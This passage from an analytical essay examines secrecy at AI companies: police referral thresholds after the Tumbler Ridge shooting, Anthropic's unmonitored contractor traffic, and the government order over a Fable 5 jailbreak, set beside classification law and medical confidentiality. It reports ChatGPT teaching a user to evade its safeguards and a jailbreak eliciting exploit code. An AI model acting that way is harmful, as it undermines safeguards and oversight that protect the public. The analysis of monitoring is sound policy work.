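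The old test gave the wrong answer in this case by OpenAI's own later standard. The company apparently saw a problem with the test before the shooting, but O'Leary mentioned no review of earlier bans under the new criteria. An outside body that knew about the change could have asked for such a review. A review might not have saved lives, since officers might have visited and found no grounds to act. British Columbia, however, claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

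The province filed that lawsuit in California in September. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Later that week she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*).

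By then an American journalist had obtained and published some of the conversations. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), they showed that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its own safeguards. O'Leary's letter had covered detection and referral, but not how ChatGPT answered the shooter. Without the conversations, the public could debate whether OpenAI should have called the police, but could not see that the chatbot itself might have been at fault. The good reasons not to publish every message, including the risk of imitation, apply much less to letting an official body read them in confidence.

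### Where to set the threshold

Choosing a threshold for referring accounts to police involves a trade-off. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 accounts a year reach the last stage of review and 20 of them belong to people who will later attack someone.

| Test | Referrals | Future attackers referred | Other people referred | Future attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 5 | 95 | 15 |
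| Looser | 1,000 | 12 | 988 | 8 |

The looser test finds seven more attackers and sends the police to 893 more people who would have harmed nobody, or about 128 for each extra attacker. Whether that is worth it depends partly on what officers do when they arrive, since a quiet conversation does much less harm than an armed raid. Elected governments usually make this sort of choice about policing, but here a company makes it, and the public does not know the numbers.

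The company may not know them either. The police might tell it what came of a referral, but if it decides not to report a user, it will usually hear nothing more unless there is an attack. Innocent people visited by the police may prefer not to publicise it. Both mistaken referrals and missed threats can therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a company treats similar users alike. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two users Anthropic reported. On a Friday afternoon in August, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning and banned his account. He said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. About six weeks later, a Florida woman told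 Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office. An automated system flagged her messages, staff read them, and Anthropic reported her. Deputies arrested the woman, who said she used Claude as a diary, and she now faces a felony charge.

Brinsa objects that Anthropic has not published who decides whether to report a user to police, how fast or against what threshold. He does not think it should have kept quiet about either user. The different outcomes may be due to the two police forces rather than to Anthropic, and two cases are too few to establish a pattern. But outsiders cannot find out why the first referral took more than three days. The scan might have been slow, the review might have waited for the weekend to end, or staff might have doubted the threat.

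### Publishing totals without methods

Public reporting on police wiretaps offers a model for how AI companies could publish more about monitoring users. Every year the US federal courts publish a Wiretap Report, which gives the number of wiretaps that judges authorised, the offences involved, and the number of arrests and convictions that followed. It does not name the targets or explain how to detect a tap.

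AI companies already publish figures on police requests for users' data. In its report for the second half of 2025, OpenAI counted 75 government requests for the content of users' data and disclosed data in response to 62. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data for one. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 content requests and 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026. Readers can see that demand roughly doubled and that claiming an emergency does not guarantee access, but they learn nothing that would help them evade a scan. The figures leave out cases in which the company reports a user to the police on its own initiative.

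On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11 per cent of appeals succeeded, compared with about 3 per cent in the previous half-year, when Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. The rate may have risen because more of the bans were mistaken, or because Anthropic had begun to review appeals more fairly. A journalist or a regulator can't tell which from the totals, but can use them to decide what to ask.

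They show little about violence, however, because they combine every kind of violation, including using Claude from an unsupported country. The hub also counts 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation that passes reports of child abuse to the police. The hub gives no count of referrals like those in San Francisco and Florida.

Readers also need to know what a total counts. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the same centre in the first half of 2026, but the number of people it reported may differ from that figure. OpenAI explained in an earlier report on child safety that it may submit several reports about one user or one image, and that supplements also count as reports.

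On 30 October, eight months after O'Leary's letter, OpenAI gave its first quarterly figure for referrals about violence, which was more than 200 between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter and no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. Without these, readers cannot tell whether 200 is a lot, or whether the new criteria changed anything.

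OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories. One was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities, and the farmer spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The referral may well have protected a child. But a company that picks its own examples is unlikely to pick a mistaken referral, so the two stories cannot show how often referrals go wrong. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) also presents selected cases of misuse, so it has the same limitation.

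OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The first is due in early 2027 and will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo found no commitment to publish particular figures.

A useful report would give the number of accounts that staff reviewed for violence, the number of bans and referrals, and the usual time between a flag and a referral. It would also include what the police found, when they are willing to tell the company. The most informative figure might be the number of people who committed serious violence after reviewers had decided not to refer them. In the invented example, that figure would be 15 under the strict test and eight under the looser one. It would be an undercount, because OpenAI could include only attackers whose accounts it had identified, but it would show whether Tumbler Ridge was a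 rare mistake.

An offender could not learn from any of these numbers which words set off a flag. A count of one in a small country might identify somebody, but the company could avoid this by combining countries or delaying publication until an investigation ended. The protective argument for withholding such totals therefore fails at premise 5, because narrower withholding would be enough.

### The gap in Anthropic's monitoring

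Even good totals of flagged conversations would not show that some conversations were never checked. Anthropic pays outside vendors for contractors who talk to its models and rate the answers to produce training data. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed on 14 August that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any of this traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and generated around 133 million exchanges.

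The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to a reviewer. The raw transcripts survived, but nobody had been prompted to look at them. Anthropic left the vetting of contractors to the vendors and later concluded that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about.

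While the gap was still open, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, which rated the risk from its models as very low. In August the company admitted that that assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised its rating for February to low.

To find out what had happened, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message humans had sent through the platforms in that period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

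| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Number that staff reportedly read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None |
| Deliberate testing of the safeguards | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either peaceful or harmful purposes. Anthropic judged that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

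Reading all 62 was the right priority, since these transcripts had no innocent explanation in advance. The evidence about the testers is weaker. If 34 of their 378 transcripts had contained real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in 20. This matters because Anthropic thought a hostile person could probably have got a job with a vendor before April 2026, including as a tester. The whole review also depended on Sonnet 5 detecting dangerous content. A figure for how many planted examples it caught would have made the result more convincing.

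Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also doubts that short conversations are as safe as Anthropic suggests, because someone trying to make a weapon may be stuck on a single problem that one good answer might solve. He still rates the overall biological risk as low, and thinks Anthropic was right to worry most about what the gap implied, which the company described as "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

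The public could not have found this gap by reading the February report, because Anthropic had not considered the platforms when writing it. People who test public models for jailbreaks would probably have missed it too, since the classifiers were running on the versions they attacked. METR examined part of the report with access to non-public material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers were willing to disagree with Anthropic, but their task did not include the biological safeguards.

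An auditor with a wider task could have asked for a list of every route by which people reach the models, sent a harmless test message along each one, and checked whether it appeared in the logs. The auditor would have needed access to Anthropic's systems, but Anthropic would not have had to publish how the classifiers work. Requiring Anthropic to publish the share of all traffic that the classifiers cover might have had the same effect, because someone there would have had to count the exchanges the classifiers did not cover.

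Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has had the power to request an outside review of these risk reports. That was too late for the February report, and the trust did not request a review of the August one. Mowshowitz thinks it should request one next time.

Outsiders did expose a different failure on the same platforms. In April 2026, a tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable. The access had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic cut it off within 90 minutes of learning about it.

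Anthropic disclosed both failures voluntarily, although it fully redacted another incident in the same report. One reason it gave for the disclosure was that other developers might check for the same gaps. There is some evidence that disclosure has this effect. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had run a test in which a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and found out only in a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. As of August, The Next Web had found no rival that had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

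## What government secrecy shows about security claims

AI companies have cited safety as a reason for secrecy for only a few years, and outsiders have seen little of what they withheld. The US government has cited security for much longer. Many of its old secrets are now public, so outsiders can sometimes compare what officials claimed about a document with what was in it.

### The rules for classifying information

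American officials classify information under *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) checks how agencies use the classification system. The order was still in force in August 2026, when ISOO's director cited it in the office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* as the source of the system's rules.

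Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials they have delegated this power to may decide that new information is secret. ISOO's *Report for Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) counted 1,678 such officials at 17 agencies. The government must own or control the information, which must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence methods, or the weaknesses of systems that matter to national security. The official must also conclude that unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe that damage. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify the information, the official must not classify it.

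Information is classified as Confidential if its release is expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official must normally mark the document with a name or identifier, a short reason, and a date or event that will end the secrecy. The usual limit is ten years, and an official can extend it to 25. Records of lasting historical value then become unclassified automatically unless the agency claims an exemption, and fewer exemptions are available at 50 and 75 years. The longest protection goes to the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

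Section 1.7 forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. Because the ban applies to motives, an agency may still lawfully keep an embarrassing document secret if its release would also damage national security. Someone who cannot read the document will have trouble telling which reason led the official to classify it.

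The damage test is close to premise 1 of the protective argument, that publication would enable serious harm. The order also covers part of premise 5 by requiring officials to mark which portions of a document are classified and, where feasible, to put a small secret portion in a separate addendum. It is weaker on premise 2, because a leak does not automatically declassify a document, and an agency can keep treating a page as secret after a newspaper has printed it. On premise 4, the order lets an agency head release properly classified information in exceptional cases if the public interest outweighs the damage, but no one can use that provision to make a court order the release.

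### Why overclassification persists

Overclassification means keeping government information secret when releasing it would cause no harm that the classification rules recognise. Officials admit that it happens. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) refers to "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification".

In 1997 a bipartisan commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent the public cannot know. The commission wanted Congress to write the classification rules into law and require a demonstrable need for each secret. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Congress largely ignored the recommendation, and executive orders still supply nearly all the rules. Nuclear weapons information, which has its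 own statute, is the main exception.

Officials overclassify partly because they risk more by releasing information than by withholding it. If an official is unsure about a memo and releases it, she may lose her job if it helps an adversary, or go to prison in a serious case. If she marks it Secret and it was harmless, nobody outside will read it and complain. The order allows the same sanctions for wrongful classification as for a leak, including suspension and dismissal, but agencies rarely punish anyone for excessive secrecy. The Knight First Amendment Institute proposes financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and awards for employees who successfully challenge a classification.

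A mistaken decision to classify information also spreads to other documents, because staff who repeat the information in a new document, or follow a guide that lists what is secret, must mark the new document too. In 2017, the last year with usable figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million of these derivative ones, or more than 800 for each original. In fiscal 2023 ISOO found that 70 per cent of the 38 guides it reviewed broke at least one requirement, and a year later it found faults in eight of nine. Many of the faults were clerical, such as a missing contact, so these figures don't measure how much information is wrongly secret. But about 13 per cent of the 38 guides gave no reason for classifying some or all of their items, which is more serious because the damage test depends on the reason.

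Appeals provide better evidence. If an agency refuses to declassify a document, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). Its members are senior officials from the Departments of Defense, State and Justice, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the National Archives. The figures come from a presentation at the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019).

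| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| Fiscal 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Fiscal 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |

Over 23 years, the panel at least partly overruled the agency on three out of four documents. Its members come from the departments that keep the secrets, so its decisions are hard to dismiss as the views of campaigners for openness.

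These figures show that agencies often keep withholding information that other officials, looking at the same pages, would release. They don't show that three-quarters of all classified documents should be public, because appealed documents are not a random sample. Requesters choose them, presumably with some idea of what they can win, and LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) describes how a small group of researchers dominates the process. The three people who received the most documents between 2015 and 2019 succeeded, at least in part, with 88 per cent of the documents they had appealed for. The panel also chooses which appeals to hear early, and may favour those that raise new issues. Age matters too, because a document that was rightly secret in 1975 may be harmless 40 years later. And a partial release may be only a few sentences.

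The appeals are also slow. In fiscal 2023 the panel decided 18 and closed another 29 without a decision, while more than 1,200 were waiting. At that rate it would need about 26 years to clear the backlog, even if no new appeals arrived. ISOO wrote in August 2026 that more than half of the waiting appeals had been filed because an agency missed a deadline. ISOO plans to send some back to the agencies and settle others in groups.

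### The accident report in *United States v. Reynolds*

On 6 October 1948 an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, during a flight to test secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 people on board died, including three civilian observers. The observers' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the surviving crew's statements.

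The Air Force refused. Its Secretary filed a formal claim of privilege stating that the plane had been on a highly secret mission. Its chief lawyer swore that handing over the material would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. The government offered instead to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors about anything that was not classified.

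The trial judge ordered the government to show the documents to him alone, so he could check whether they contained secrets. When it refused, he treated the negligence as established and awarded damages. The appeals court upheld his decision.

In 1953 the Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that a judge must decide whether a claim of privilege is justified without forcing the government to disclose what the privilege protects. The government has to show a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim, but no need can override a real military secret. In this case the widows could question the survivors, and the plane had been testing secret equipment. The justices thought these facts were enough to uphold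 the claim, and they did so without reading the report. The widows later settled for less than the trial judge had awarded.

In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the dead observers, obtained the accident report through a website that sold old crash records. The Air Force had declassified it during the 1990s. The report described an engine fire, mistakes by the crew, and the Air Force's failure to fit heat shields that its own technical orders required. It did not explain how the secret equipment worked.

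The families concluded that the Air Force had lied to the courts to hide its own negligence. They asked the courts to reopen the case, but in 2005 a federal appeals court ruled against them in *Herring v. United States*. The judges required proof that an officer of the court had intentionally deceived the court, and found none. They understood the Air Force to have claimed that the report would reveal the workings of the B-29 and its mission, not only those of the test equipment. The report did discuss the aircraft in some detail, so the sworn statements could reasonably be read as true.

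Both sides can be partly right, because an official can sincerely overestimate a danger. The court in *Herring* decided only whether anyone had committed fraud, not whether the widows should have had the report in 1950. Even on the court's reading, premise 2 looks doubtful. The Soviet Union had kept several B-29s that landed on its territory during the war, copied the design, and flown the copies in public in 1947, though it may not have known about later changes to the American planes. Premise 5 looks weaker still, since the Air Force could have removed any references to the mission and handed over the pages on the engine. If the justices had read the report, they could at least have asked about this.

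### The hydrogen bomb article

In *United States v. The Progressive* the danger was much easier to see. In 1979 the magazine planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had read public sources, toured weapons plants and interviewed people in the field, all without access to secret documents. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The government asked a federal court to stop publication under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats weapons design information as restricted from the moment anyone produces it.

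In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren barred publication of the article, although he knew that American courts almost never stop a publication in advance. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, because making a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industry and a fission bomb to set it off. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. Such a country would be in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, able to use the information but not to discover it quickly. Warren wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", while a mistaken ruling against the magazine would restrict its freedom to publish. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

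This is a strong case for premises 1 and 4, but premise 2 failed within six months. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed report on thermonuclear weapons, which the government had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Then Charles Hansen, an amateur who studied nuclear weapons, wrote his own account of the design in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

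No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article, but that is weak evidence that Warren was wrong about the risk, since a government that used it would be unlikely to announce it. A better criticism is that the lawsuit gave information away. Without the lawsuit, readers would have had to guess whether an unknown journalist's theory was right. By going to court, the government told them that the theory was worth taking seriously, which is an example of Bostrom's attention hazard.

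An AI company could face the same problem with a researcher who works out how to get past a biology classifier. If the company threatens to sue him, it may confirm that his method works. It might protect people better by publishing nothing and quietly repairing the classifier. The government did not have that option, because it could not change the laws of physics.

### The mosaic argument and private review by a judge

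Morland built his article largely from facts that were harmless separately. Governments often argue more generally that an adversary can piece such facts together, like the tiles of a mosaic, to reveal something dangerous. American courts had accepted this reasoning by the 1970s. It explains why an agency may refuse to release a document that looks trivial to a judge, who does not know what else a foreign intelligence service has collected.

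The argument could apply to an AI safeguard. Suppose a company publishes the subjects its classifier covers, each subject's monthly false alarm rate, and the dates it retrains the classifier. An attacker who saw false alarms on one subject fall sharply after a retraining might guess that the classifier had become more lenient there, and try that subject first.

But almost any fact could be part of some mosaic, so the argument has no natural limit. Pozen wrote in a 2005 article that the mosaic theory was essentially valid but that agencies had used it in ways nobody could show to be false. The order contains a partial remedy. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified items only if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the damage test and is not apparent from the separate items. Someone who makes a mosaic claim should therefore be able to tell a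 reviewer which other pieces matter and what an adversary could infer from them. In the classifier example, the company could do this in two sentences. It could then publish the false-alarm rates once a year instead of withholding them entirely.

The reviewer can be a judge who reads the document in private, as the trial judge in *Reynolds* proposed to do. In 1974 Congress overrode President Ford's veto to make clear that judges may do this in freedom-of-information cases, even with classified documents. Showing a document to one judge adds little risk of a leak, and the judge can check whether it contains what the government claims. This would have helped with the accident report, because a judge needs no special training to see that most of it is about an engine.

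Review by a judge helps less when the dispute is about what an adversary could do with the information. The judge usually hears an explanation only from the side that wants secrecy, and may defer to that side because the judge can't test the explanation. Warren had affidavits from scientists on both sides and still found it hard to decide. A judge who read the design of a safeguard classifier would probably have the same difficulty, and would need help from someone who could attack the classifier.

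### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The court papers in those cases have been public for decades. The government's reasons for acting against Anthropic in June 2026 are still partly secret, although the action affected hundreds of millions of people.

Amazon contacted administration officials on Thursday 11 June, two days after Fable 5 was released and just after Anthropic had withdrawn its silent interventions. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

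Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a model available only to selected partners. According to the source, the government cited a "national security threat" but offered no details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred it from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone.

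Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter "did not provide specific details" of the security concern. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order.

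The White House did not immediately respond when Albergotti (2026) asked about the order while reporting *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. Over the weekend, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account on X. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the government then acted reluctantly (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Sacks said he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would go "back into general release" (InfoQ, 2026).

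These accounts can partly be reconciled. Officials may have spent hours asking for a repair without explaining why a narrow bypass was so dangerous, and Amodei may have refused because he saw no serious danger. Nolan also relays a Semafor report of a more serious reason for the request, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

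Four days after the order, a Wall Street Journal reporter said in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that officials had released little about what Amazon had found. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

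Anthropic gave the fullest public description on 30 June. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, attackers who lost access to Fable 5 could still get the same help elsewhere.

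Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and it chose the models and ran the tests. The government may also have feared that the same kind of bypass would eventually open up abilities that only Mythos had, since an official told Axios that no other model reached the bar Mythos had set. That fear would be reasonable, but neither Anthropic's description nor Moussouris's suggests that Amazon had shown this happening.

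The government had a good reason not to publish a working bypass on Friday afternoon, while the public could still use the model. The reason was much weaker by about 10 p.m., when users had lost access, although the technique might have worked on other models or on Fable 5 after its return. That reason never justified withholding details from Anthropic, which had built the safeguard and needed them to repair it. If the evidence came from an intelligence source, officials might have had to protect the source, but they could have said that such a reason existed.

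An official who classifies a memo must record a reason and a date when the classification ends. Those rules did not apply to the export-control letter because it was not a classification decision, and the law behind most Commerce Department export controls exempts the controls from much of the usual court review. A historian seeking a classified memo from 1975 therefore has a clearer path of appeal than Anthropic had when it lost its newest product in an afternoon. Anthropic said it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

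On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Working with the government, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the lifting as a result of these security commitments.

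Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear which changes had satisfied his department, particularly on access by foreign nationals. The order had concerned foreign nationals, yet the published fix applied equally to all users. Perhaps nationality was never the main worry, and export control was the quickest power available. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

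Some observers suspected that the order was punishment for Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's contract terms. Sacks denied that it was. Dean Ball wrote that he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on one company or extreme caution about security. Even a short written statement of the expected damage would have given outsiders something to test, as the accident report eventually did in *Reynolds*.

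Anthropic may have made the order easier to justify by saying in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that Anthropic itself had written the legal basis for the order by describing its product as a munition. That is a little unfair, since a company should be able to warn of a danger and describe its safeguards without losing its product. But a company that asks the public to accept general statements about danger is in a weak position to object when officials do the same. Nolan also quotes Ben Murphy, of the Institute for Progress, who warned that the order could make AI developers less willing to be open with the government.

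### Where the comparison with companies fails

Most of the limits on officials who classify information do not apply to companies. Apart from some recent duties to justify redactions in safety documents, no general rule requires an AI company to describe the damage that disclosure would cause before it withholds information, set a date for releasing it, or let anyone appeal. Some of the government's limits would not suit companies, such as the ban on using secrecy to restrain competition, because protecting a design from competitors is an ordinary and lawful reason for a trade secret.

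Companies also lack the government's main power over leakers, criminal punishment. The United States can imprison an official who leaks a classified document. An AI company can dismiss an employee who leaks, sue her, or ask prosecutors to treat the leak as theft of trade secrets. It has little power over journalists, as Meta found when Reuters obtained its chatbot standards. Customers can also study a deployed model directly, whereas the public cannot examine a spy satellite. A company should therefore be less confident than a government that its secrets will last, and premise 2 will more often be false.

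The incentives inside government agencies and AI companies are probably more alike. An employee who approves releasing a safeguard's details will get the blame if an attacker uses them, but nobody is likely to blame a colleague for removing a harmless page. A company has some reason to resist this caution, because openness can win over customers and regulators, but the company gets that benefit while the employee bears the risk.

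Secrecy periods would need to be much shorter than ten years. ChatGPT has existed for less than half that time, and a company may replace a classifier within months. The company could keep the classifier's details secret until it is replaced, and extend the secrecy only if the new version shared the old one's weaknesses.

Companies could also avoid the problem that makes the appeal figures hard to interpret by having an outside reviewer assess a random sample of withheld items. If the reviewer judged that 30 out of 100 sampled items could be published safely, the true share across all the company's withheld items would probably be between about 21 and 39 per cent. The US government has no comparable estimate for its own secrets.

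## What medical confidentiality shows about withholding for someone's good

Governments classify documents mainly to keep them from enemies. Doctors, hospitals and psychologists rarely have that reason, but they also withhold information to protect people. They do it in at least four ways, which are easy to confuse.

Suppose a woman goes into hospital for back surgery. Patient confidentiality prevents her doctor from telling her employer that she has depression. If the surgeon doesn't tell her about a risk of the operation because the news would seriously harm her, he is relying on therapeutic privilege. If a nurse then gives her the wrong dose of a drug, the hospital may refuse to show her lawyer what staff said when they reviewed the mistake. A psychologist who tests her memory afterwards will not let her see the questions in advance.

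| Practice | Who holds the secret | From whom | For whose benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient confidentiality | The doctor | Everyone except the patient and those treating her | The patient, and others who might avoid doctors they could not trust |
| Therapeutic privilege | The doctor | The patient | The patient |
| Protected error review | The hospital and its reviewers | Courts, lawyers and the public | Future patients, and the staff who speak up |
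| Test secrecy | Psychologists and test publishers | People who may take the test | Everyone who relies on the results |

An AI company's withholding can resemble any of these. If it refuses to publish the chats of a user it reported to the police, it resembles a doctor protecting a patient's confidences. Not telling users which phrases bring up a helpline is closer to therapeutic privilege. An internal report on a failed safeguard is like an error review, and an unpublished set of dangerous questions for testing models is like a psychological test. The score at which a biology classifier blocks a request has no good counterpart here, because the company is hiding it from attackers, and medicine offers little guidance on attackers.

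The four practices have different limits, so it matters which one a company is really relying on. A patient can waive confidentiality, for example, because it exists for her benefit. If a user asks whether staff read her own conversations, refusing to tell her cannot protect her privacy, so the company needs another reason to refuse.

### When a patient threatens someone else

The best-known limit on confidentiality comes from the California Supreme Court's decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff.

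Moore and two psychiatrists decided that Poddar should be committed for observation, and Moore told the campus police. Officers detained Poddar, found him rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The head of psychiatry then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered Moore's notes destroyed, and told staff to take no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Poddar killed her in October. This is her parents' account, which the judges had to assume was true because the case had not gone to trial.

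The court held that a therapist who determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. He has the same duty if other competent therapists would have seen the danger. Depending on the case, he might have to warn the victim, tell the police or take other steps. Moore had told the police, but the court still allowed the parents to sue over the failure to warn.

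One of the therapists' two main objections was that nobody can reliably predict violence. The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies argued that such predictions were wrong more often than right, and that the errors usually overstated the danger. The court accepted that prediction was difficult but thought that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. It also pointed out that a warning does far less to a patient than locking him up. Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He did not want to make therapists liable for failing to predict violence, since he doubted that the profession had any standard for predicting it.

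The other objection was that patients would stop talking freely if therapists could repeat what they said. The majority replied that confidentiality must give way where disclosure is essential to avert danger to others: "The protective privilege ends where the ..." But it also noted that patients often voice threats and rarely carry them out. It told therapists not to reveal threats routinely and, when they have to reveal one, to do it discreetly and preserve as much of the patient's privacy as they can.

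Buckner and Firestone (2000), in *Where the Public Peril Begins*, recall that many observers at first thought the decision was an aberration that other courts would not follow. Most American states have since adopted some version of the duty, or at least allow therapists to give warnings. But the objection about candour may have been stronger than the majority thought. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared states before and after they introduced such rules, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5 per cent. One explanation is that dangerous patients stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists stopped treating them. Edwards could not observe what anyone said in therapy, so this explanation is less certain than the estimate, which itself depends on the states being comparable.

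The ruling rests on the special relationship between a therapist and a patient, so it does not settle what AI companies owe to people their users threaten. The court cleared the campus police because they had no such relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff. The ruling is still relevant to whether companies should keep secret their thresholds for referring users to the police. Confidentiality protects what a patient says, but it has never covered the rule for when a therapist may repeat it. Anyone can read that rule in the court's opinion, and many therapists explain it at the first appointment. A company can therefore cite users' privacy as a reason to withhold their messages, but not its general test for referrals or its yearly totals.

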